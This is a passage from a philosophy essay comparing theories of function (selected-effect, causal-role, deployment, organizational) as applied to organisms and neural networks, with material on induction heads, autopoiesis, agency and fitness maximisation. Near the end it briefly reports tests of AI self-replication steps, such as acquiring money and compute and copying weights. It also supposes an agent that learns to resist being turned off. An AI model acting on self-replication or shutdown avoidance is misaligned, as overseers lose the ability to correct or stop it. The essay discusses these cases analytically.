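Evidence of a selected effect has to come from the network's past. Showing that a component was useful and is still there is not enough. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that states that help a model give true answers persist through fine-tuning because they carry information that matters to the task. That may be right, but weights also persist if nothing changes them. To show that a component is there because of its effect, researchers would have to intervene in training and see whether the component develops differently.

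In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues came close to this. They trained small transformers with two layers of attention heads on sequences made from images of handwritten characters. Each sequence showed two characters with their labels, then another character of one of the same two types, whose label the network had to give. The labels were random in every sequence, so the network could not memorise them and had to copy the right one. The standard version had 50 characters, 5 labels and 78,400 different training sequences.

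At first the network learned only to choose between the two labels it had just seen, which gave an accuracy of about 50 per cent. After a long plateau the loss fell suddenly, induction heads formed in the second layer, and accuracy rose to 99.99 per cent. The network also did well on characters and pairs of labels that were not in its training data.

Singh and colleagues then ablated the eight heads of the second layer one at a time. Removing Head 3 lowered accuracy by only a point or so, and removing any other head made almost no difference. But when the researchers turned off all of the layer's heads except one, several could perform the task well alone. Head 3 reached about 98 per cent accuracy, roughly the same as the other seven combined. The heads add to one another's effects, but ablating them one at a time hides this and makes most of them appear to do nothing.

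To test whether the redundancy still mattered during training, Singh and colleagues retrained the network eight times from the same starting weights, each time with only one working head in the second layer. Every version eventually learned the task, but the sudden fall in the loss came later than in the full network. The version with only head 3 learned fastest, which may be why head 3 became the strongest when all eight trained together. The extra heads seem to have sped up learning, although the network didn't need them to reach its final performance.

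For their main experiments the researchers used a method they call clamping, in which they fix part of the network's activity at the right values from the start of training and let the rest learn. A simplified version of their toy model, with single numbers in place of lists, shows why this is informative. Suppose the network succeeds when the product of three weights is 1, so that

L = ½(1 − abc)²  and  ∂L/∂a = −(1 − abc)bc

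If all three start at 0.1, the gradient for a is about −0.01, so training hardly moves it at first. Each part improves slowly while the others are poor, and then all three improve quickly together. If we instead clamp b and c at 1, the gradient for a starts at −0.9, which is 90 times as steep, and a approaches its final value without a plateau.

Singh and colleagues looked for parts of the induction circuit that behave like a, b and c, using a network whose only head in the second layer was Head 3:

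| What they clamped | What the network still had to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a fall lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| All of the first layer's work | Matching and copying in the second layer | A sharper fall, lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | Matching, including the first layer's work | A short plateau, then a fall lasting about 50,000 steps |
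| All of the matching | Copying | Smoothly |
| The first layer's work and copying | Matching in the second layer | Nearly smoothly |

Researchers concluded that three processes interact: the first layer's use of the previous token, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the label. Earlier researchers had paid little attention to copying because it seemed easy. Experiments with different data supported this division. Adding more types of character made the network slower to learn matching but not copying, while adding more labels made copying much harder but not matching.

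These results show that matching has a causal role in the finished network and that training strengthens it because it contributes to a correct label, since the gradient for the matching weights depends on whether the copying works. This undermines an argument Cummins gave for separating functions from explanations of why parts exist. He held that an organism has a part because its genes specify it, whatever the part does, and that selection only affects which organisms survive. Natural selection, he wrote, "cannot alter a plan, but it can trim the set". Gradient descent does alter the plan, according to how well the network performs. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* argues more generally that Cummins was wrong to exclude history from functions altogether, though it accepts his account of what functional analysis explains.

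The study still has limits as evidence for selected effects, because Singh and colleagues used a small network and artificial data and were not testing a theory of function. They made the task easier or harder but never made copying useless. They could have done that by restarting training from just before the induction heads form and drawing the correct label at random.

Components that outlast their usefulness would distinguish the accounts even more clearly. If developers fine-tuned a network without weight decay on text in which copying neither helps nor harms, an induction head might remain for a long time. It would have no causal role in the new task, but it would keep its function if past selection is enough. On Godfrey-Smith's version of the theory, on which only recent selection counts, it would eventually become a vestige like the ostrich's wing. Singh and colleagues observed something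 related in the first layer, whose heads lowered the loss early in training by acting directly on the output. By the end, cutting that direct route reduced accuracy by only 0.01 of a point, but the layer was still supplying the induction heads with information. This looks more like acquiring a new use, as feathers did, than like becoming a vestige.

### Functions from what people want

A network is also an artefact, and the parts of an artefact can get their functions from its maker's intentions, as a camera's shutter does. In *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024), the philosopher Clint Hurshman doubts that the parts of a neural network can get functions this way. A camera's maker has beliefs about what the shutter does, but the engineers who train a network usually have no idea that a particular head copies labels, so they cannot have intended it to.

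*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, replies that people's intentions for a whole system are enough to give its components functions. It says that a system has the "deployment function" of doing G if people design, deploy or use it to do G, and that a component has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to G by doing F. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, the chatbot has the deployment function of answering them, even if it learned only to predict text. Each component that helps it answer has the deployment function of doing whatever it does to help.

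The paper's example is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because minerals in it form plates that resist fractures. The Romans could not have known this, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. According to the paper, the minerals had the function of forming the plates because the plates helped the concrete survive as the Romans wanted.

The example is good evidence that people can benefit from a mechanism on purpose without understanding it, but it is less useful for separating intentions from history. If Roman builders kept using the recipe because earlier harbours had lasted, then the minerals were also there because of their past effects, and they might have the same function under Millikan's theory. A network that someone has just put to a new use would be a clearer case, since the intention would exist without the history.

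The paper claims that its account, unlike one based on causal roles, can explain malfunction, because the system is supposed to do G and a component that fails to make its characteristic contribution is therefore malfunctioning. It also claims an advantage over selected effects, because interpretability researchers usually want to explain or improve how a model does what people now use it for, which may differ from what training favoured. The second point is convincing. The first needs more work, because by the paper's definition a component has a function only if it contributes, and a broken one does not. The paper needs a standard for what counts as "characteristic", perhaps what the same component did before the fault or what it does in other copies of the network. Using the component's past would bring in some history, while using other copies would bring in a comparison with what is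 typical, as in Boorse's account.

A component can also have different deployment functions for different users. If one person uses a chatbot to teach chemistry and another uses it to write fraudulent emails, the same attention head can contribute to both aims. A filter that blocks the fraudulent emails would perform its function for the developer while obstructing the fraudster's purpose. This may be acceptable for an artefact, since a knife can also serve several purposes, but anyone who says a component is malfunctioning has to specify whose purpose it fails to serve.

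### Three verdicts on an induction head

Suppose a company uses a language model to draft letters, and one of the model's induction heads helps it repeat a customer's unusual surname correctly. Suppose also that training strengthened the head because copying repeated words lowered the loss. All three accounts then agree that the head is for matching and copying, but they disagree when circumstances change.

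| Situation | Causal role | Selected effect | Deployment function |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fault in the stored weights stops the head from matching | It no longer has the function | It malfunctions | It malfunctions, if the standard comes from its earlier or typical contribution |
| The head copies a misspelling that the user wanted corrected | It has a role in producing the error | It does what training favoured | It works against the user's purpose |
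| The company switches to a task in which copying never helps | It has no function in that task | It keeps its function, at least for a time | It loses its function |

The misspelling is the hardest case for anyone who wants a single standard. The head has matched the right word and copied its misspelling accurately, so an engineer who inspects only the head will find no fault, but the user gets a worse letter. On the selected-effect account, the problem lies in the circumstances, as it does when a frog's detector responds correctly to a moving pellet. On the deployment account, the head fails to contribute to the user's aim, but it is unclear whether the head malfunctioned or whichever components should have stopped it from copying here did.

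The first case is more complicated if other heads compensate for the damaged one and still copy the surname correctly, because the letter may then be unchanged. On the selected-effect account, the damaged head malfunctions even though no customer could notice. On the deployment account, it also falls short of its usual contribution, although the system does exactly what the company wants. An engineer can use Cummins's account to identify which heads are producing the surname now, but that account gives no reason to call the damaged one faulty.

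## Functions as contributions to self-maintenance

The theory of selected effects bases its standard of malfunction on a part's history of selection, and Cummins's account has no such standard. The organizational account is meant to base one on the present. It defines a part's function as what the part contributes to a system that maintains itself and so maintains the part. A heart is supposed to pump because, if it stops, the animal dies and so does the heart.

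### From Kant to autopoiesis

The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Judgement* (1790), which compares organisms with watches. One wheel of a watch moves another but does not make it, and a watch cannot replace a missing wheel. A tree makes its own leaves, and the leaves keep the tree alive. Kant called organisms natural purposes because their parts produce one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, he thought the teleology we see in nature is only apparent and comes from the limits of our minds.

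In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed a modern version called autopoiesis, or self-making. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes the components it needs to continue, including a boundary. In a cell, chemical reactions make the membrane, which keeps the chemicals concentrated enough to react. Maturana and Varela thought that living things have no purposes and that functions exist only in an observer's description. Varela later changed his mind, and in a 2002 paper he and Andreas Weber argued that autopoiesis gives organisms real purposes.

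Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, think the concept doesn't make clear what the circle consists of. Many natural processes are circular. Water evaporates from the sea, falls as rain and flows back, but nobody thinks that rain has the function of refilling the sea.

### Constraints that maintain one another

Montévil and Mossio solve this by distinguishing processes from constraints. A process is a change, such as a flow or a chemical reaction. A constraint affects a process but stays the same while the process happens. A sloping plank, for example, makes a ball roll one way without the plank itself changing. Whether something is a constraint depends on the timescale. An enzyme is unchanged by the quick reaction it speeds up, but over hours or days it breaks down and the cell has to make more.

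The ball does nothing to make or repair the plank. In an organism, by contrast, the constraints depend on one another. A set of constraints has closure if each one needs others in the set in order to exist and also helps to maintain others. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman, whose work Montévil and Mossio draw on, compared this with an engine. The engine's cylinder makes hot gas do work by confining it, but people built the cylinder. A cell uses some of the work it does to build the structures that make the work possible. Matter and energy constantly flow through the cell, so closure applies only to its constraints.

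Suppose that a droplet with plenty of raw material contains 100 copies each of two enzymes, A and B. A tenth of each breaks down every hour, and every ten copies of one enzyme assemble one new copy of the other. Each enzyme loses 10 copies an hour and gains 10, so the numbers stay the same. If a chemical change then stops B from assembling A, the numbers after *t* hours are

A = 100 × 0.9ᵗ

B = 100 × 0.9ᵗ × (1 + t/9)

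After a day there are about 8 copies of A and 29 of B, and after two days there are fewer than one of A and about 4 of B. The faulty enzyme, B, disappears because it no longer assembles A, which makes B. For defenders of the organizational account, the standard B has to meet is assembling A, because otherwise the system that contains B will cease to exist.

### The heart and the candle flame

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, had already defined functions by a circle of this kind. A trait has a function if and only if it meets three conditions:

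- It contributes to maintaining the organisation of the system it belongs to.
- That organisation helps to produce and maintain the trait.
- The system is differentiated, meaning that it makes distinct structures that help to maintain it in different ways.

The heart meets all three conditions. Its pumping carries food to the cells and waste away from them, the body grows the heart and keeps it alive, and the body has many other organs that do different things.

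A candle flame also maintains itself by keeping the temperature high enough for burning, vaporising wax and drawing in fresh air. Mossio and colleagues accept that the burning continues partly because of its own effects, which they count as a simple form of teleology. But they deny that anything in the flame has a function, because all its chemicals contribute to a single structure. They argue that this one structure both vaporises wax and draws in air, whereas a cell makes a membrane to do one job and DNA to do another.

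Garson objects that closure of constraints also occurs in many simple non-living systems. In *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2017) consider it highly unlikely outside biology, but possible in ecosystems and symbioses. A few non-living cases might not matter much, since none of the three conditions requires a system to be alive. If a chemist made my droplet of enzymes, a defender of the account could accept that A and B have functions.

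The second condition separates functions from things that are merely useful. Oxygen helps maintain an animal, but the animal does not make it. The account also treats new and vestigial traits differently from the theory of selected effects. A useful new mutation can have a function immediately, and a trait that selection once favoured loses its function when it stops being useful.

### Failing hearts and spectacles

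Mossio and colleagues say that a dysfunctional trait meets the second and third conditions for having a function but fails the first. Yet a trait that fails any of the conditions has no function, so there seems to be nothing for it to fail to do. They avoid this contradiction by assigning functions to types of trait in classes of similarly organised systems. A failing heart malfunctions because hearts help maintain bodies organised like the one it belongs to.

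This makes the standard depend partly on a comparison, as Boorse's does, but the comparison is with systems that share an organisation rather than with what is typical. It gives a better answer about Swampman than Millikan's theory does, because his damaged heart would malfunction just as yours would.

Some functions are not essential to survival. A person who loses their sight can find food and move around in other ways. Mossio and colleagues describe this as shifting to a different "regime of self-maintenance". The eyes still have a function in the regime that depends on vision.

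Regimes also allow a trait to have secondary functions. The nose's primary function is to warm and moisten air, but it may have the secondary function of holding up spectacles, since seeing well helps some people maintain themselves. Heart sounds may also gain a function in a regime that includes doctors. Mossio and colleagues can rank such functions below primary ones, but anyone who regards them as lucky accidents will think the account counts too many effects as functions.

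### Reproduction and cancer

Semen is a serious problem for the account. It fails the first condition for the parent because it does nothing to maintain the animal that produces it. It fails the second for the offspring because, although it helps to create them, they did not produce it. Yet inseminating an egg seems as clear a function as any in biology.

Gerhard Schlosser and Peter McLaughlin defined a trait's function by how the trait helps to reproduce itself, whether in the same organism or in a new one. Craig Delancey objected in 2006 that keeping one heart alive is very different from causing new semen to exist in another animal, and proposed separate definitions for the two cases. Other philosophers treated a species as a larger self-maintaining system, but Delancey pointed out that species have no clear boundaries or stable form.

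Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological organization and cross-generation functions*, reply that parent and offspring together form one self-maintaining organisation. We treat a growing animal as one system, even though its materials and shape change, because each stage passes its organisation on to the next through a material connection. They argue that reproduction does the same over a longer period, since part of the parent becomes part of the offspring. On this view, semen helps maintain the parent-offspring organisation over generations, as the lungs maintain an animal over seconds and the stomach over days, and whether we consider the parent alone or the pair depends on what we want to explain.

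Comparing reproduction with growth is reasonable, but a parent and its offspring can live at the same time and compete for the same food, which an animal and its younger self cannot do. The material connection also extends beyond two generations. If it is enough to make parent and offspring one system, then cousins belong to the same system through their grandparents, and so do all living things with a common ancestor. Saborido and colleagues choose the scale of the system according to what they are explaining, but this weakens the claim that the organisation itself determines what its parts are for.

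Saborido and colleagues' version deals better with harmful traits that sustain themselves. A tumour makes more of itself, so a definition based on a trait's own reproduction may imply that it has a function. Saborido and colleagues can deny this because the tumour damages the organisation that supports it. But whether something has a function depends on which organisation we consider. Tasmanian devils can catch a facial cancer from one another through bites, and its cells have outlived the animal they came from. The cancer has no function in a devil's body, but its cells maintain themselves and pass on their organisation, so their parts seem to have functions, as a parasite's do. This seems right to me, since researchers do describe how cancers normally work.

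### Another account from history?

In *The Organizational Account of Function is an Etiological Account of Function*, Artiga and Martínez argue that the solution for semen gives up what was new about the organizational account. They also extend the problem to behaviour. Greylag geese make calls that stop their young from trying to fly too soon, which helps the goslings but arguably not the parent.

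Artiga and Martínez's main argument concerns a donkey's semen. This semen may never have fertilised anything, so its function cannot come from anything it has done itself. The semen of earlier donkeys helped to maintain the organisation of donkeys, and this organisation now produces this donkey's semen. Artiga and Martínez point out that someone who explains functions by history would cite the same fact, that semen helped this donkey's ancestors to reproduce. If so, the self-maintenance account has no advantage over the historical one, since this semen's function does not depend on anything it now does.

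In *Functions, organization and etiology*, Mossio and Saborido answer that the relevant system is not the lineage. They describe closure as a network of mutual dependencies abstracted from time, in which it does not matter what produced what. This makes functions independent of history again, but it is hard to combine with their earlier work, because the second condition is about what produces the trait and their treatment of semen relied on one generation passing its organisation to the next.

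The two accounts still differ about Swampman, who has no ancestors. His semen has a function if closure is a pattern of dependence that humans share, but it has none according to the theory of selected effects.

Artiga and Martínez think their conclusion also applies within a single lifetime. A heart is here today partly because it pumped yesterday, so a past effect explains a present part. Mossio and colleagues can accept this kind of history because it concerns the individual animal and involves no selection. Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the free energy principle*, also connect persistence with history. They start from Karl Friston's principle that living systems persist by acting to keep what they sense within an expected range, and argue that any system that persists this way has a proper function in Millikan's sense. If they are right, the two accounts are closer than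 either side usually suggests.

### What an agent needs

An animal's parts can contribute to its maintenance without the animal doing anything, as when it sleeps. In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde asked what more a system needs to be an agent. They work in the enactive tradition, which explains mind by an organism's active dealings with its surroundings, and they gave three conditions:

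- **Individuality.** The system's own activity separates it from its surroundings. A cell makes its membrane, but a person decides where a thermostat ends and the heating begins.
- **Asymmetry.** The system sometimes controls its exchanges with the environment. A bird that adjusts its wings in the wind does this, and a blown leaf does not.
- **Normativity.** The system regulates those exchanges by a standard that comes from its own organisation, so it can succeed or fail by that standard. A muscle spasm starts inside a person, but the person is not regulating it towards anything.

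A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions because it makes its own boundary, controls its swimming, and will starve if it keeps going the wrong way. An agent in this sense therefore needs no brain and very little intelligence.

Butlin, by contrast, asks whether a system has learned from the consequences of its actions, so the two views can disagree about the same system. Barandiaran and his colleagues count a bacterium that has learned nothing as an agent. On Butlin's view, a game-playing network can have goals even though nothing it does keeps it in existence.

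### A model that stays the same when it fails

A trained language model is complex, and its components contribute to its answers in different ways, but those answers do not maintain the components. An induction head that copies a surname correctly does nothing to preserve the weights that make copying possible. The weights would remain even if it copied the wrong name for a year, or if nobody ran the model at all. Montévil and Mossio similarly note that the parts of a computer do not disintegrate when someone takes it apart.

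On the organizational account, then, the head has no function in the model considered alone. The third condition fails too, because the model did not make its differentiated parts. Nothing is at stake for the model when it answers, because a wrong answer does not make the next one harder to produce.

Training with weight decay comes closer, since a useful weight then stays large because of its effect on the loss. This meets part of the second condition, because the training setup maintains the weight, but the weight does not maintain the setup in return. The program would calculate gradients just as well if the loss stayed high, whereas a body cannot keep supplying blood to a heart that has stopped.

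In *Transforming Agency* (2024), Barandiaran and Lola Almendros applied the three conditions for agency to language models. They concluded that a model lacks individuality, because its activity neither produces nor directly affects it, and lacks normativity, because it does not generate its own norms. They thought it partly fails the asymmetry condition, since it is not the lasting source of its exchanges with people. They called ChatGPT a "library-that-talks", which can take part in purposeful activities without having purposes of its own.

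Of the three verdicts, the one on asymmetry depends most on how people use the model. A chatbot responds only when prompted, but a program can call the same model repeatedly for hours and let it choose which files to open and which commands to run. Such a system controls much of its exchange with its surroundings. Its weights are no more at risk than the chatbot's, so the other two verdicts don't change.

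### Small worlds and mimicry

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman went further in 2022 and argued that there are limits to what algorithms can do. Their argument concerns affordances, the opportunities that things offer to an organism. Kauffman has often used the example of a screwdriver, which can turn a screw, open a tin of paint or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. He holds that nobody can list all its uses in advance or deduce the next one from those already known. Organisms find new uses because they have goals that come from staying alive. An algorithm cannot do this, they argue, because it works only with possibilities that its programmers defined beforehand.

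Jaeger later called artificial intelligence "algorithmic mimicry" and contrasted it with life in three ways. Organisms make themselves and set their own goals, while someone outside an algorithm sets its target. An organism's body and its information processing are inseparable, while engineers keep software as independent of hardware as they can. Organisms live in a "large world" of badly defined problems, while algorithms operate in a "small world" where every problem is well defined.

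The first two contrasts describe current models fairly well, but the claim about small worlds is less convincing. A language model has a fixed vocabulary, but it can combine the words in practically unlimited ways, and animals also have a fixed set of sense organs. Models regularly suggest uses for objects that no programmer listed. Roli and his colleagues could answer that models recombine what people have written and that people decide which suggestions work. That may be true, but it would only show a difference in where the goals and standards come from. It wouldn't show that there are uses an algorithm could never find.

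### Machines with needs

One response to the objection that nothing matters to a machine is to build machines that can be harmed. In 2019 Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed robots with soft, easily damaged bodies full of sensors. Such a robot would have to keep its internal conditions within safe limits, much as an animal regulates its temperature. Man and Damasio suggested that the robot might then evaluate events by their effects on its own survival and have something like feelings.

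Such a robot could fail by a standard connected with its own condition. But keeping a variable steady is not enough for closure, since a thermostat does that too. A robot that recharges its battery keeps itself running but does not make or repair the battery. One that could mend its skin would meet the second condition for that part, and one that could rebuild its motors would come closer to closure. The conditions of the organizational account are therefore hard for engineers to meet, but none of them requires organic parts.

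Researchers in artificial life have tried to create the whole circle of self-maintenance in software. In 1974 Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe described a program in which simulated particles move on a grid. A catalyst turns some of them into links, the links join into a closed chain around the catalyst, and new links replace those that decay. In 1997 Varela and Barry McMullin reported that the original program had relied on a rule missing from the published description.

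Even when the program works, people disagree about whether the result maintains itself or only represents something that would. The chain affects where the simulated particles go. But the computer applies the rules of the grid whether or not the chain survives, and the chain doesn't have to gather energy to keep the computer running. A defender of artificial life could reply that cells don't maintain the laws of physics either. I think the comparison fails for energy, because a cell has to obtain its own.

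Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, takes another route and asks how an agent could choose its own goals. Reinforcement learning usually starts from a reward that does not depend on who receives it. A subjective function depends on the agent's internal state. Gershman's example is expected prediction error, which for a goal *g* comes to

U = V − V̂

where V is the total future reward the agent would actually get by pursuing *g*, with later rewards counting for less, and V̂ is its current estimate of that total. The agent prefers goals that will turn out better than it expects. Suppose it has mastered one maze, so V and V̂ are both 0.9, while a second maze has a V of 0.6 and a V̂ of 0.2. The scores are 0 and 0.4, so it chooses the second. As it learns, V̂ rises to 0.6 and the agent moves on. An impossible maze, with both values at 0, never attracts it.

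This shows that a machine's goals can depend on its own history and change without a programmer choosing each one, but it does not give the agent needs. An agent that chose badly would learn less but would not fall apart, and someone else wrote the rule for choosing. Gershman also points out that we can rewrite any such agent as an ordinary one by treating its internal state, such as hunger, as part of the environment. Whether an objective belongs to the agent then depends partly on how we describe the agent, so an organizational theorist would say we should judge by what keeps the agent in existence.

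### Earning its upkeep

Another reply is that people maintain useful models. Suppose a model earns a company $120 a day and its servers cost $100 a day. If its answers get worse and it earns only $80, the company turns it off. The model's activity therefore helps pay for the electricity and repairs that keep it running, and a component that improves its answers contributes to its maintenance.

Mossio and colleagues allow heart sounds a function in a regime that includes doctors, so they cannot easily dismiss the loop for including people. The company also has differentiated parts, including accountants, engineers and the model. The model can therefore have a function, and perhaps its components can too. But the self-maintaining system is the company together with its model, and the model, like an organ, can have a function within that system without having a goal.

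The case would change if a model arranged its own upkeep. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published tests of the steps involved in self-copying, including obtaining money and computers, copying the weights and keeping the copy running. Models could do many of these steps in simplified settings but had trouble with others, such as passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. Models have improved since, so these results may understate what current models can do.

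A model that kept paying for its own servers would help keep itself running. It would still depend on chips and power stations that people build, but animals also depend on food and oxygen that they do not make. A defender of the organizational account could reply that an animal turns food into its own organs, whereas the model would only rent finished hardware. This reply makes sense, but it would be weaker if the model also directed the repair and manufacture of its hardware.

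Copying itself would not be enough to make a system self-maintaining. A computer virus copies itself, but a copy stored on a disk lasts without doing anything.

### Competence without stakes

A chess program can beat every human player while meeting none of the conditions for a self-maintaining agent. It does not make itself, it waits for its turn, and losing does not harm it. On Nagel's analysis, it still pursues checkmate, just as a coding agent pursues a working program when it tries another method after the first fails.

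Defenders of the organizational and enactive accounts can accept all this. Barandiaran and Almendros do not deny that language models perform well, but they locate the purposes in the people who built and use the models, much as a guided missile has its target because someone chose it. Because this position does not make having purposes depend on skill, no level of skill could refute it, and it gives little help in predicting what a system will do. Roli and his colleagues make a riskier claim, that systems without their own goals will be limited in what they can achieve. Each new ability that a model shows in unfamiliar situations counts against this claim, unless they can say in advance which abilities the model will never have.

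A system might protect itself without having a stake in surviving. Suppose an agent trained with reinforcement learning is rewarded for keeping a website online, and the site goes down whenever the agent's program stops. The agent may learn to restart its program and to avoid being turned off. On the organizational account, turning it off would not harm it, but anyone who tried would have to deal with its attempts to stay on.

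## Whether organisms or evolution maximise fitness

Biologists often describe an animal as if it were trying to leave as many descendants as possible. They say that a mother rat kills malformed pups because she doesn't want to waste resources on them, and that worker honeybees eat one another's eggs because they would rather raise the queen's young. Okasha points out that such statements give the evolutionary reason for the behaviour and not its immediate cause, which in the bee is hormonal.

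In his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Samir Okasha uses the term "agential thinking", adapted from Godfrey-Smith, for explaining evolution in terms of agents and their goals. He distinguishes two types. In type 1, the agent is something that evolution has produced, usually an organism. A cactus, for example, has the goal of surviving and grows spines to achieve it. In type 2, the agent is natural selection itself, which people describe as picking the best design. According to the philosopher Robert Wilson's review of the book, Okasha thinks type 1 is generally justified but type 2 often leads to confusion.

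### Unity of purpose

Okasha argues that saying the bee has a goal adds something to saying that its egg-eating has a function. In his view, ascribing a goal to the whole organism amounts to claiming that its traits evolved because they all contributed to one overall end, its fitness. He calls this unity of purpose. A person's aims also have to fit together reasonably well, or nobody can tell what the person is trying to do.

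Parasites can destroy this unity. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke forages like other ants, but every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The fluke needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle, so the climb serves the fluke's reproduction rather than the ant's.

An organism's own genes can also conflict. An animal normally passes each of its two copies of a gene to half of its offspring, because meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, divides the copies equally. Some genes reach more than half of the offspring. The best-known example is the t haplotype, a block of linked genes on one chromosome of the house mouse. In males with one t chromosome and one normal one, the t genes impair the swimming of sperm carrying the normal chromosome. *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* reports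 that these males passed t to 89.7 per cent of 175 offspring when they mated with normal females. Females with one t chromosome passed it to 51.8 per cent of 203 offspring, not significantly different from half.

Suppose that t is rare, that its carriers are as fertile as other mice, and that females pass it on at a rate of exactly 0.5. Carriers then pass t to about 70 per cent of their offspring on average, so its share grows by about 40 per cent per generation. This growth does not require t to benefit the mouse, and t is harmful because embryos with two copies of this version die. When two carriers mate, about 45 per cent of their embryos (0.897 × 0.5) should have two copies. These deaths limit the spread of t, and *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* puts the share of mice that carry it at between 0 and about 30 per cent, depending on the population.

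Nobody can explain this trait by what the mouse is trying to achieve, but such cases are exceptions. According to *A meiotic driver alters sperm form and function in house mice*, the damage leads to selection for genes elsewhere in the genome that block the harmful genes. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, write that selection usually acts in the same direction on most of an animal's genes, which is partly why treating the whole animal as an agent works so well.

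Wilson objects that unity comes in degrees, in people as well as other organisms. Some plants produce no working pollen because of genes in their mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Plants usually inherit mitochondria only through the egg, so the lack of pollen doesn't make these genes less likely to be passed on. Okasha holds that this male sterility can be a goal of the genes but not of the plant. Wilson asks why we shouldn't say that the plant tolerates it. We could, but the sterility evolved because it benefits the mitochondrial genes, not because the plant tolerates it. Still, Wilson is right that there is no exact point at which an organism becomes too divided to count as an agent.

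### Selection that lowers mean fitness

If evolution picked the best designs, selection should not make a population less fit on average. But suppose that animals meet in random pairs and each one either cooperates or defects, in the same way as its single parent. Two cooperators have 3 offspring each and two defectors have 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector has 5 and the cooperator 0. If *p* is the share of cooperators, the average numbers of offspring are

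- cooperators: 3p
- defectors: 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p
- everyone: p × 3p + (1 − p)(1 + 4p) = 1 + 3p − p²

Defectors always have 1 + *p* more offspring than cooperators, so they spread. As *p* falls from nearly 1 to 0, mean fitness falls from nearly 3 to 1.

When everyone defects, mean fitness is as low as it can be in this game. Yet no animal could do better by behaving differently, because a lone cooperator would have no offspring instead of 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each player's strategy is the best reply to everyone else's. Type 1 agential thinking describes the result well because each animal behaves like a rational player, but type 2 describes it badly because an agent choosing a design for the population would have chosen cooperation.

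Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, separates four claims that people often confuse:

| | At equilibrium | Away from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness | A population is stable if and only if its mean fitness is at a maximum | Selection reliably pushes mean fitness up |
| Individual fitness | A population is stable if and only if every organism has the feasible trait that is best for its own fitness | Selection reliably pushes the population towards that point |

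The game is a counterexample to both claims about mean fitness. It fits both claims about individuals if "best" means best given what the others do. As Birch (2017) argues in *Fitness Maximization*, none of the four claims implies any of the others.

The claims about individuals have exceptions too. Where malaria is common, one copy of the sickle-cell gene protects people against it, but two copies cause a serious anaemia. Selection keeps both versions of the gene in the population, so some people always have a trait that is worse for them than another. There may also be no equilibrium. In a cycle like rock, paper, scissors, each type replaces the one before it and is then replaced by the next, without the organisms becoming better adapted overall.

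Selection can lower mean fitness even when an individual's fitness does not depend on how common its type is. In 1964 the statistician P. A. P. Moran showed this with a model of two interacting genes. Mean fitness can fall because sexual reproduction reshuffles genes, so a gene that worked well in a parent may end up in a worse combination in its offspring.

### Fisher's theorem

These examples seem to contradict R. A. Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection". Fisher wrote in 1930 that mean fitness increases at a rate equal to the additive genetic variance in fitness, which is the variation due to the summed average effects of individual genes. A variance cannot be negative, so the theorem seems to imply that mean fitness cannot fall.

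In 1972 George Price proposed a different reading, which the mathematician Warren Ewens later developed, on which the theorem concerns only part of the change. We calculate that part by letting the frequencies of genes change while keeping their average effects on fitness at their original values. For separate generations, the theorem then states that

partial change in mean fitness = additive genetic variance in fitness / mean fitness

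Suppose that half the animals in the game cooperate. Cooperators have 1.5 offspring on average and defectors have 3, so after one generation the share of cooperators falls to 0.5 × 1.5/2.25, or one third.

| | Cooperators' fitness | Defectors' fitness | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before selection, half cooperate | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 |
| One third cooperate, with the old fitness values | 1.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
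| One third cooperate, with the new fitness values | 1 | 2.33 | 1.89 |

The partial change is the rise in mean fitness from 2.25 to 2.5. This rise of 0.25 equals the variance in fitness, 0.5625, divided by the original mean of 2.25, as in the theorem. But everyone now meets more defectors, which lowers mean fitness by 0.61, so overall it falls by 0.36.

Fisher attributed the first part to natural selection and the second to a change in the environment, which here has to include the other animals. Birch objects that selection can cause both parts. In the game, selection increased the number of defectors, which lowered everyone's fitness. Okasha suggested in 2008 that the theorem describes selection acting in a constant environment. Birch replies, convincingly, that the environment cannot stay constant if selection itself changes it. The theorem is true, but it does not show that evolution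 tends to make populations fitter.

### Inclusive fitness

An animal sometimes has fewer offspring because it helps its relatives, so the number of its own offspring can't be the only thing it appears to maximise. In 1964 W. D. Hamilton proposed inclusive fitness instead. To calculate it, we start with the offspring an individual would have without the help or harm it receives from others' social behaviour. We then add the effects of its own behaviour on the number of offspring that it and others have, multiplying each effect by relatedness. This is 1 for the individual itself, 1/2 for a full sibling, 1/8 for a cousin and 0 for an unrelated animal. Hamilton's rule follows, which is that selection favours helping if

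rb > c

where *c* is the number of offspring the helper loses, *b* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness. If helping costs an animal one offspring and gives the recipient three more, selection favours helping a full sister, because 1/2 × 3 is 1.5. It does not favour helping a cousin, because 1/8 × 3 is only about 0.4.

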